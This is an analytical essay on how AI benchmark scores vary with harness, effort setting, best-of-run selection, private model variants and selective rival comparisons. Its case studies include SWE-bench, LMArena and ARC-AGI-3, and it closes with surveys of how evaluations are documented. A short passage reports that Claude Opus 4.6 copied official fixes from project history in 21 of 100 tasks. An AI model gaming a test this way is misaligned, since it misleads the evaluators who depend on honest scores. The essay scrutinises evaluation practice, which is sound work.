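The new scores were still below the companies' own. *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's announcement on the blog gu-log, gives 68% for GPT-5.1, against the 76.3% OpenAI reported, and 74% for GPT-5.2. Vals AI and the SWE-bench team, two other outside testers, provide a check on these figures. Both use a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. The table takes the SWE-bench team's scores from Willison, and most of the company scores from a guide to SWE-bench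 Pro by the software company Morph (2026), which also lists results for Verified.

| Model | Company | Epoch AI | Vals AI | SWE-bench team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 68% | 69.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 74% | 75.8% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | – | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | – | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | – | 88.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | – | 95.0% | – |

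For the first four models, the outside scores are 2.6 to 8.3 points below the company's. gu-log attributes all of GPT-5.1's gap to the harness, which is more than the evidence supports. Epoch AI bans network access, limits tokens, omits 16 tasks, and removes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the fix.

Two of these differences probably matter little. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks would have moved GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. It has also seen models reach the token limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. The harness, the prompt, the environment and the effort setting could all have contributed to the rest of the gap in scores.

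For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the gap disappears. Vals AI measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with the same minimal harness, higher than any company-reported score in Morph's list. It also measured Inkling Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, at 82.2%, two points above the company-reported score. An outsider's simple setup doesn't always produce a lower number. This may be because newer models need less help from specialized tools, or because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap.

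Vals AI also ran two models in their makers' own harnesses, and both did worse. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the minimal harness and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal harness, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in a harness from the company Factory.

These runs also differed in cost. Opus 4.8 took almost nine and a half minutes and $1.92 per task in the minimal harness, but two and a quarter minutes and $0.67 in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 cost about half as much in Codex as in the minimal harness. The models may have scored lower because they did less work, so the results don't show that either company's harness is worse at equal cost.

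The size of the effect also depends on the model. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published results, lists scores for Claude Opus 4.5 from 77.8% to 79.0% across three harnesses, a range of 1.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in the same three harnesses run from 68.4% to 76.0%, a range of 7.6 points. Readers therefore can't correct a company's figure by subtracting a fixed amount for its harness.

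### Scale AI's runs on SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, tests models on the 731 public tasks and publishes a leaderboard. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes runs of the same tasks in two harnesses: Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and Codex, OpenAI's own product. CAIS ran the OpenAI models at extra-high effort.

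| Model | Company | Scale AI | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.1% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | – | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | – | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.4% | 41.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 46.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 51.9% | 56.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 45.9% | 51.4% | – |

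The widest gap between a company's score and Scale AI's is 15.4 points, for GPT-5.2 Codex. Scale AI's test conditions vary between entries, according to Morph's account of the leaderboard's footnotes, although Morph calls the figures "the only directly comparable SWE-bench Pro numbers". The top three entries, including GPT-5.4, ran in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness that Vals AI uses, and the others ran in an older harness. Some entries had a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, while the rest had 250 turns and no cap. GPT-5.4's lead of 18.1 points over GPT-5.2 Codex on this leaderboard may therefore be partly due to the change of harness.

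Mini-SWE-agent also had a fault that could raise scores. Morph describes a March 2026 report that the tasks came with each project's full history, so a model could find the official fix and copy it. The person who filed the report found Opus 4.6 doing this in 21 of 100 tasks. The Mini-SWE-agent maintainers have since closed the report, but Scale AI has not said which version it used for the top three entries.

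Turn limits have had a large effect on this benchmark. Scale AI allowed 50 turns and $2 per task for the original paper, then announced new runs with 250 turns and no cost limit because the old limits held the models back. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in the paper, 36.3% at high effort in Scale AI's first list of new runs, and 41.8% on the later leaderboard. At least two limits changed, and the effort setting may have too.

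OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later used the low starting figure in a claim about progress, describing leading models as improving from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% came from Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5 with Anthropic's own harness. Measured from GPT-5's later 41.8%, the improvement would be 38.5 points instead of 57.0, and the two scores would still come from different harnesses.

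Another popular comparison involves an undisclosed change of model. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) reports a 17.3-point gap between Anthropic's scores and Scale AI's "within a single model family". That figure is Anthropic's 69.2% for the newer Opus 4.8 minus Scale AI's 51.9% for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6 alone, the gap is 1.5 points. The article also attributes differences of 10 to 20 points to the harness, but the scores in its own example, Opus 4.5 in three different agents, differ by at most 5.2 points.

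CAIS's runs are better evidence because CAIS changed only the harness and kept the tasks and hardware the same. Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex added 4.2 points for GPT-5.4, 12.4 for the mini version and 14.7 for the nano version. OpenAI's published scores are another 3.0, 3.7 and 0.3 points higher. Some of that remaining gap may come from CAIS hiding each project's history and blocking access to GitHub, from hardware differences between CAIS and OpenAI, or from sampling error.

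In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored within 0.2 points of Anthropic's published figure, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points above its published figure. Anthropic evidently did not need an elaborate harness to reach its published scores, and its own setup may have lowered Opus 4.6's score.

Morph also summarizes a smaller test by the research center imec, which ran 64 of the tasks in Claude Code, Codex and a third harness, Pi. The test used fixed hardware and two open models whose developers make none of these harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 tasks in Claude Code, 31 in Codex and 28 in Pi, while GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32. With so few tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The difference in cost was clearer, with GLM-5.3-Flash using $22.80 worth of computing in Codex and $45.00 in each of the other two.

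### An audit of cybersecurity tests

The studies so far mostly treat the harness as a single unit. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, took the whole process apart for eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions and ten models. Most of these benchmarks ask questions about security knowledge or the analysis of threats, so a model usually writes an answer instead of working through a long coding task. The study describes the score of model *m* as

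score = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*)))).

A benchmark score depends on which questions are used, how they are turned into prompts, how the model is run, how its answers are extracted and marked, and how the marks are combined. A change to any of these can move the score of an unchanged model.

Berriche and colleagues changed one setting at a time where possible. If a setting affected only the marking, they re-marked stored answers, which isolates its effect exactly. On one test, the marking program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The released program ignored the unreadable answers and reported a score of 100.0%. Counting them as failures gives 0.2%.

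If a setting affected the prompt or how the model ran, the researchers had to generate new answers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a test called SecEval because the software limited it to five tokens per answer, while the service hosting it required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the marking program counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. With a limit of 16, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. Qwen3.6 gained 85.9 points on a different test, but the researchers changed the stopping rule, the token limit and the method of extracting answers all at once.

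They then standardized nine settings as far as each benchmark allowed and ranked the models again. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On one benchmark, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, where 1 means the same order and a negative number means the order tended to reverse. This main result combines several changes, so it can't show which setting caused a particular move.

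The largest effects were breakdowns, and typical ones could be much smaller. Changing the method of extracting answers changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. A company that got 0.3% for its own new model would almost certainly notice the fault before launch. It might be slower to notice a fault that lowered a rival's score by a few points. GPT-5.4, one of the two commercial models in the study, never moved more than one place in the rankings.

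### One harness for all, or each company's own

Testers who use a common harness want differences in score to come from the models. Vals AI gives this as its reason for offering every model only a command line, though it accepts that a given model might do better with a different harness. The SWE-bench team has a leaderboard for complete systems and, according to its page on SWE-bench Verified, keeps a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard to compare the models themselves. Epoch AI adds that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning it to the test. If a company tries twenty versions of its software and keeps the one that scores best, its score on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified may improve more than its ability to fix other bugs.

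One reason to test a model in its company's own harness is that customers use it that way. A programmer who pays for Codex gets its tools and prompts along with the model, and CAIS's results suggest that GPT-5.4 nano with only a command line is a much weaker product. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best current systems can do. Willison notes that using one prompt for every model doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses.

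Using the same harness for every model also favors some models over others. In Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points on SWE-bench Pro. But GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the companies' own figures and by 7.2 on Scale AI's leaderboard, where the two models ran in different harnesses. Epoch AI tries to reduce this bias by giving every model a command line, an editing tool in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's.

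Even with identical testing software, a model's score can depend on the interface or hosting service used to reach it. Epoch AI cites two companies' results. OpenAI found that its newer programming interface adds up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, and MiniMax reported a 23-point gain on another test from using its own interface. In one of Epoch AI's trials, the hosting service did not receive the effort setting, so one of OpenAI's open models performed the same at all three effort levels.

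Testing models in a common harness estimates how they compare when they have the same tools. Testing each model in its own company's harness estimates what a customer can get from the model and the software sold with it. Either method can support a ranking if the tester applies it to every model in the row and allows similar effort and time. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 row follows neither method, since Astra had the features its maker designed for it and Sol did not.

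A comparison of coding scores can depend on whose test results a company cites for its rivals. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) charts two results for Claude Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1: 84.3% as OpenAI reported it and 88.0% in the harness Anthropic used. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, which is 4.5 points above the first result and 0.8 points above the second.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result on its leaderboard, clearly labeled. It is keeping the standard harness because it allows comparisons between companies, and because ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra's entry would show 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, while Sol's would show 7.8% with the standard harness and no adapter result.

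## Selecting the best run, setting, benchmark or rival

OpenAI had two valid ARC-AGI-3 results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, and put the higher one in its headline. Developers make similar choices throughout a launch post when they decide which run, setting and model version to report, which benchmarks to include and which rivals to compare against. If they pick the flattering option every time, the post can give a wrong overall impression even if every number is true.

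### The best of several runs

Suppose a company runs one model five times on the same 500 tasks and publishes the highest score. The model always solves 325 of the tasks, never solves 75, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. It therefore solves 375 on average, or 75.0%. Only the 100 uncertain tasks vary between runs, so the score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 1.0 percentage point.

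Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one run scores *x* or less. The highest of *N* independent runs is *x* or less only if all of them are, which has probability *F*(*x*)^*N*. That is smaller than *F*(*x*) whenever *F*(*x*) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the highest run tends to exceed a typical one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the size of the gap:

E[highest run] − E[one run] = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)^*N*) d*x*.

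The integral is positive whenever the scores vary. If they are normally distributed, it equals 1.16 standard deviations for five runs, so the company should expect to publish about 76.2% for a model that averages 75.0%.

| Runs | Expected gain, standard deviation of 1.0 point | Expected gain, standard deviation of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.74 |
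| 10 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.37 |

The effect on a ranking can be larger than one would expect from these numbers. If the first company reports the best of its five runs and a rival runs an equally good model once, each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest. The first company therefore comes out ahead five times in six, ignoring ties.

The standard deviation in this example is realistic. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on evaluating coding agents, reports a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs of the model GLM-5.1 in an identical configuration. Of 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time and failed one every time, and its results on the other 16 changed between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove the randomness from a model's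 choice of words.

Researchers sometimes openly report their best run. *Lita* (2025), which presents a simple coding agent, reports the highest of four runs on SWE-bench Verified because some uncertainty remains at temperature 0, although that is a better argument for averaging. The paper takes comparison scores from companies and other teams and, for fairness, converts those that omitted tasks to the full 500. This gives the scores the same denominator but doesn't correct for choosing the best of four runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that choice alone would add about 1.5 points relative to a rival's average or single run.

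Run-to-run variation is separate from the sampling error that comes from the choice of tasks. In the example, the model's average score would change if it were tested on a different 500 bugs of the same kind, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Combining this with the 1.0 point between runs gives the 1.9 points from the simple formula, because the squares of the two errors add. All five runs use the same 500 tasks, so an easy set raises all their scores equally and doesn't add to the gain from picking the best run.

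*DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing coding agents cheaply, measures only the variation between runs, by repeatedly drawing one of the four published outcomes for each DeepSWE task. The resulting error bar can indicate how much a company might gain from a lucky run, but not how the model would do on other tasks.

### The maximum at any effort

OpenAI's rule for the Astra tables is to publish "the maximum at any effort". This is easier to defend than publishing the best run, because customers can choose the effort level but can't control random variation between runs. If Astra really does better at high effort than at maximum, they can use high effort.

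Still, the rule tends to push scores above what any one customer would get, partly because of noise. The highest score from six effort levels benefits from luck just as the highest from six runs does, and OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it did at each level. The best level can also differ between tests. Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort on FrontierCode and at extra-high effort on Frontier-Bench.

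Suppose a model scores 70% and 60% on two tests at high effort, and 66% and 64% at maximum effort. It averages 65% at either setting. A table that reports the better score on each test would show 70% and 64%, an average of 67%. To get that performance, a customer would have to know in advance which setting suits each task.

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 may be an example of this kind of selection. The 98.6% in OpenAI's draft and the 99.9% in its published post match ARC Prize's adapter results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced the first with the second, as its rule requires. (Forlini gives the later figure as 99.99%, which is probably a slip.)

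This is an inference from two matching numbers, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The company told Forlini that it always verifies scores before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. It also mentioned ARC Prize's independent result of 99.9% and said reasoning level is one of the factors that affect a score. OpenAI could have measured 98.6% in its own test and then switched to ARC Prize's figure. The match with the maximum-effort row would then be an unremarkable coincidence, since four of the six adapter scores lie between 98.0% and 98.6%.

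The 1.3-point change hardly matters when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But it means the post now describes two configurations of Astra as if they were one. The 99.9% score comes from high effort, while the claim that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels comes from ARC Prize's run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%.

### Llama 4 and private variants

A company can also test several versions of a model and publish the score of one that customers can't use. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), supported its claim about Maverick's value for money with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which it credited to an "experimental chat version". LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard based on votes from visitors, who enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better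 one.

Within days, LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head comparisons, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It had ranked second, while the standard Maverick ranked 32nd. That gap in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have similar ratings.

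Meta had disclosed that the rating belonged to an experimental version, but not how that version differed from the downloadable one or what rating the downloadable one would get.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, said rumors that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions were "simply not true" and blamed uneven quality on unfinished implementations. His statement, as quoted in ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*, does not address the accusation that Meta tested one version and released another. Forlini describes the denial more broadly than the quoted words support.

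Yann LeCun later admitted in an interview with the Financial Times that the results were "fudged". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This suggests that the problem went beyond LMArena, but neither Slashdot nor The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* names the other benchmarks. The Decoder also notes that LeCun claimed to have had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his knowledge may have been second-hand. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta itself later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions, but doesn't quote the admission.

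Singh and colleagues tried to count the private versions companies were testing on the leaderboard. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons with an automated script that asked the unnamed models to identify themselves. They traced 27 private models to Meta and 10 to Google, plus another 16 to Meta on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. These totals are approximate because models can misidentify themselves.

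They also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In each case, a developer who could withdraw the lower-rated entry would have gained several places.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point gap between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who keeps the best of several ratings is exploiting that noise.

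LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues write in a summary box that testing 10 variants raises the best rating by about 100 points, but they write in the main text that testing 20 raises it by about 50. With normally distributed ratings, those gains would require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena also says the researchers chose the spread of ratings arbitrarily, and puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this estimate. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high.

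*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note with the same objections, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. If one variant is better and the company releases it, the test has helped everyone. Inflation from luck also shrinks on a live leaderboard as people cast new votes. But ratings in launch posts and scores on a fixed set of coding tasks don't change, so the inflation stays in the post.

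A variant can also win more votes without being better in general. Singh and colleagues trained one model with no Arena data and another with 70% Arena data. The second had a much higher win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the leaderboard (49.9% versus 23.5%), but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (65.9% versus 66.5%). LMArena replies that Arena-Hard uses a language model as judge and is no substitute for human votes.

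Both sides have an interest in the dispute, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of Singh's coauthors work at Cohere, which competes on it. Willison, who has no entry there, was disappointed by LMArena's first reply, which was that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He pointed out that companies could still test dozens of models and quietly drop the rest.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 partly addresses this. It lets any developer test several variants, but if more than 10 are tested at once, LMArena marks the released model's score as "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. The policy requires neither, so a developer can still test ten variants and publish only one, without the provisional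 label.

### Missing benchmarks and outdated rivals

A company can change how its score looks by choosing what to compare it with. In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus had scored 84.9% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Chan explains in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that GPT-4's scores came from OpenAI's launch post of March 2023. By the time Anthropic launched Claude 3, OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo.

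Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that researchers at Microsoft had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan read the researchers' code and found that the higher scores came from using GPT-4 Turbo, not from better prompts as it had seemed. GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. The scores in Anthropic's table were accurate, but they gave the wrong impression of how Claude compared with what OpenAI was then selling. Chan didn't consider this deceptive, and still thought Claude 3 was slightly better, based on personal use.

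In its launch post for GPT-4o that year, OpenAI compared MMLU scores obtained with different prompts. GPT-4o scored 88.7% with a prompt that told it to reason in steps, while the other models were tested without such a prompt. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's prompt in the caption, but not that the other models were tested without it. OpenAI also included only six of the ten standard benchmarks from Anthropic's Claude 3 post. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the missing four, but had no scores to show that it did.

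The 2026 Astra post shows how missing scores affect a comparison. Of the 40 rows in its tables, 13 have no score for any other company's model. In the other 27, Astra comes first in 21, ties for first in one and trails in five. Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Anthropic model in the tables, has no score in 10 of those 27 rows, where Anthropic's only scores come from one or both of two older Claude models.

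One missing score can change the size of a model's lead or even which model wins. On Terminal-Bench Science, OpenAI included a score for Fable 5.1, which Astra beats by 12.0 points. Without that score, the best remaining rival would have been Claude Opus 5, and Astra's lead would have appeared to be 34.6 points. On BrowseComp, Astra leads Opus 5 by only 0.7 points and Fable 5.1, which is newer than Opus 5, has no score, so adding one could change the winner.

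The newer Fable 5.1 does better than Fable 5 in 11 of the 17 rows with scores for both, worse in five and the same in one. The gaps therefore probably help Astra overall, but not in every row.

OpenAI explains some of the gaps, such as those on science tests where the Fable models refuse most questions. It doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 has no scores on two of OpenAI's internal tests, on design and data science. Only OpenAI could have supplied those scores, and it had tested Fable 5 on both. It evidently had access to Fable 5.1, since it tested that model on its internal database tasks. It may have run out of time, or it may have left the results out.

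The footnotes also show that OpenAI didn't apply the same rule to Claude's scores in every row. For OSWorld 2.0, it rejected the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card and used Claude results from the official settings. For BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it used Claude scores that reflect three modifications described in the same card. OpenAI discloses both decisions but doesn't explain why it accepted one set of modifications and rejected the other.

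At least one choice probably helps Anthropic. For ExploitGym, a hacking test, and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, the Fable scores come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Since safeguards can cause refusals, the public Fable models might have scored lower on ExploitGym. OpenAI's table also names the exact Claude version in each column, unlike Anthropic's 2024 comparison, so readers can see when a score comes from an older model instead of a newer one.

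### Best available performance

Defenders of selection usually argue that buyers want to know what a model can do at its best. OpenAI relied on the same idea when it described its revised Astra scores as a "best estimate". The argument is a good one for settings, because testing every model at its default effort would penalize a company that chose a low default, even though customers could change it in seconds.

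The defence works only if customers can make the same choice as the company. They can select a high-effort setting, but they can't select the luckiest of five runs or use a variant that the company never released. They would normally compare rival models on sale that day, including new versions sold under old names. They would also choose benchmarks that resemble their own work, which may be the ones the company left out.

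The highest observed score also differs from the best estimate of a model's performance, because luck may have raised it. A company could use one round of tests to find the best effort level, then run the model again at that level and publish only the new result. The model would still benefit from the choice of setting, but not from luck in the first round. On LMArena, new votes after a model's release serve the same purpose as the second run.

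Selecting a result is legitimate if the disclosure lets readers undo the selection. "Highest of five runs, average 75.0%, standard deviation 1.0" would do that. The Lita paper gives the number of runs but not the average, so readers can only estimate the inflation. OpenAI states its rule for selecting the effort level but doesn't identify the winning level in each row or give the scores at the other levels. ARC Prize publishes the scores at all six levels for both harnesses, so readers can apply a different rule. A company also needs to treat its rivals' results the same way as its own, or at least mark the cells where it didn't.

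It is harder to tell whether a company changed a score to correct an error or to select a better result. A correction should have a reason that holds whether the new score is higher or lower, such as a broken grader, and the company should apply the fix to every model it affects. Repeating the test under the same conditions can also help, because a score that was the best of several runs will usually fall, while a properly corrected score has no such tendency.

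Detecting this kind of selection on a single benchmark takes many runs. According to a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, summarized in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), it takes about 9 runs to detect a two-point difference and about 36 to detect a one-point difference. Checking a whole table of benchmarks is more efficient. If a company had published the best of five runs on each of 25 benchmarks, each with a standard deviation of one point, scores from one new run of each benchmark would be 1.16 points lower on average. The standard error of that average drop would be only about 0.24 points. The tester would need the company's own harness and settings, because changing those can move a score by much more than a point.

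In the ARC-AGI-3 case, 98.6% and 99.9% may both be genuine results from different effort levels, so new runs wouldn't settle it. The answer depends on when OpenAI adopted its rule of publishing the maximum. If it had the rule before seeing the scores, it was correcting a draft that didn't follow the rule, but otherwise it chose the rule that gave the better number.

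## Surveys of how benchmark results are documented

The mismatches described so far come from launches that attracted attention, so they can't show how common mismatches are. In 2026 several groups of researchers examined much larger collections of published results, mostly counting missing information, such as the settings needed to repeat a test.

### The Evaluation Cards study

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) analyzes 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Anka Reuel is one of the researchers who told Fortune that Astra's system card gave too little detail.

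The team took its results from a public repository rather than reading launch posts one by one. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues describe the repository in *Every Eval Ever* (2026). Contributors convert log files from testing software, copy leaderboards and extract scores from papers. Each record has fields for the model, the score, the tester and the settings, and contributors leave out any setting they don't know.

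Reuel and colleagues then had to work out which records belonged together, since the same model may appear as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another. They checked 200 random examples of each kind of name and found that their software had correctly matched 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names.

The paper has mismatches of its own. The abstract gives 101,843 results instead of 101,955, and an appendix describes removing duplicates from a list of 555 benchmarks and ending up with 635. The team probably updated some figures and missed others.

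The study required two fields for an ordinary test, the temperature setting and the maximum output length. For tests in which the model works as an agent, it also required the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. At least one required field was missing from 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' records had 0.0%.

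### Two rates of disagreement

Only 1.8% of the pairs of model and benchmark in the collection had results from more than one organization, so most scores have nothing to be compared with. For the pairs that did, Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates of disagreement, 7.2% and 51.9%. In both cases, they define disagreement as a gap of more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100.

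| What the study counted | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric with a required field missing | 48,698 | 50,461 | 96.5% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporting organization | about 900 | 49,865 | 1.8% |
| Those pairs with a disagreement on any metric | about 65 | about 900 | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores from different organizations for the same model, benchmark and metric, with a disagreement | 94 | 181 | 51.9% |

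The two rates have different denominators. The 51.9% covers only the 181 groups in which at least two organizations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. Each group belongs to one pair, so the groups cover at most 181 of the roughly 900 pairs. The other 700 or more pairs had no comparable scores, but they still count in the denominator of the 7.2%. Among the pairs with comparable scores, at least 36% (65 of 181) had a disagreement.

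The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often organizations disagree when their scores are comparable. But it comes from only 181 groups, and some of the disagreements may not be real. The five-point threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and on a 66-task test a difference of four tasks exceeds it. Faulty name matching can also create false disagreements. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the study lists Llama 3.2 at 20.9% from one organization and 61.8% from another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several very different sizes, so these may be scores for two different models.

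The threshold also misses small gaps, including most of those that decide rankings in launch posts. Both rates compare one organization's figures with another's, so neither measures how often a company's own figures disagree.

### Missing from the report or from the database

A field may be empty because the original report didn't give the setting, or because the setting was lost when someone copied the score into the repository. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and that any platform using the same sources would have them. But a reader of a launch post sees the post itself, and there are several signs that the repository holds less information than the original documents.

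The test plan and the run limits were missing from 100% of the agentic combinations, probably because those fields were never collected. Publishers do sometimes state run limits. Scale AI gives turn limits for SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI gave a 300-turn limit in a footnote to the Astra post, though those particular results may not be in the collection.

The study also found that the median benchmark had 3 of its 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). Most of these fields come from a separate set of automatically written descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% complete for the rest. The low median therefore mainly shows that most benchmarks had no description in the database, regardless of what their makers had published.

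The results also depend on where the repository's records come from. In May 2026, 71% of them came through alphaXiv, a website for research preprints, where scores usually come from tables in papers. Testing software can log the temperature automatically, but tables in papers rarely include it. Batzner and colleagues found the temperature in 23% of records on average when they gave each of 31 source formats equal weight. In the Evaluation Cards data, where large sources count for more, it was present for about 6% of combinations. The difference between developers and outsiders may also reflect who publishes logs.

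People who read the documents themselves found more. For *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), two people read system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and used fixed rules to classify how each document reported one evaluation. They found at least some information about the harness, budget or number of attempts in 92% of the documents, but a full account in only 13%. These figures are rough because the two readers initially agreed on this item in fewer than half of the documents. System cards disclosed the least, which Angulo and colleagues attribute to having to fit dozens of tests into limited space.

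Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, also worked from developers' own reports. They accepted only scores with documented sources and settings and collected 5,371 on 148 benchmarks, which suggests that developers disclose at least some of these details. For 38 of the benchmarks, about a quarter, they could not resolve differences in how developers had run the test. Without those 38, the remaining scores predicted models' rankings on other benchmarks slightly better, although removing them also changed the mix of subjects.

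So the 96.5% is good evidence that large databases lack the settings needed to repeat a test, but weaker evidence about what developers publish. Researchers could find out whether developers published the missing settings by checking the original documents for a few hundred incomplete records chosen at random.

The two basic fields, temperature and maximum length, also have little to do with the mismatches in launch posts. A company could report both and still compare two models run in different harnesses. GPT-5's launch post listed the 23 tasks that OpenAI had left out, which is more useful to a reader than the temperature, but neither field covers such omissions.

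### Forty technical reports

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined where 40 technical reports on open-weight models got their comparison scores. In eight reports, the developers had re-run every comparison model under one setup. In 22, they had taken some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. The other ten do not make clear whether the developers copied any scores. Eight of the 40 reports include a test by a third party.

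Copying scores is sometimes the only option, for example when a rival's model is no longer available. But when a table mixes copied and new scores, the differences may reflect test setups as well as models. Mistral avoided this in its report on Mistral 7B by running all the comparison models through its own testing software.

Türkoğlu also compared claims with evidence, which bears more directly on overclaiming. The 40 reports make 73 claims that some feature of a model's design or training is new. For 19, the developers tested the model with and without the feature while keeping the model's size and training data the same. For another 20, they compared models that also differed in other ways, and for 34 they gave no comparison. An untested claim may still be true, and these claims are about how models were built rather than how well they perform, which is what headline figures measure.

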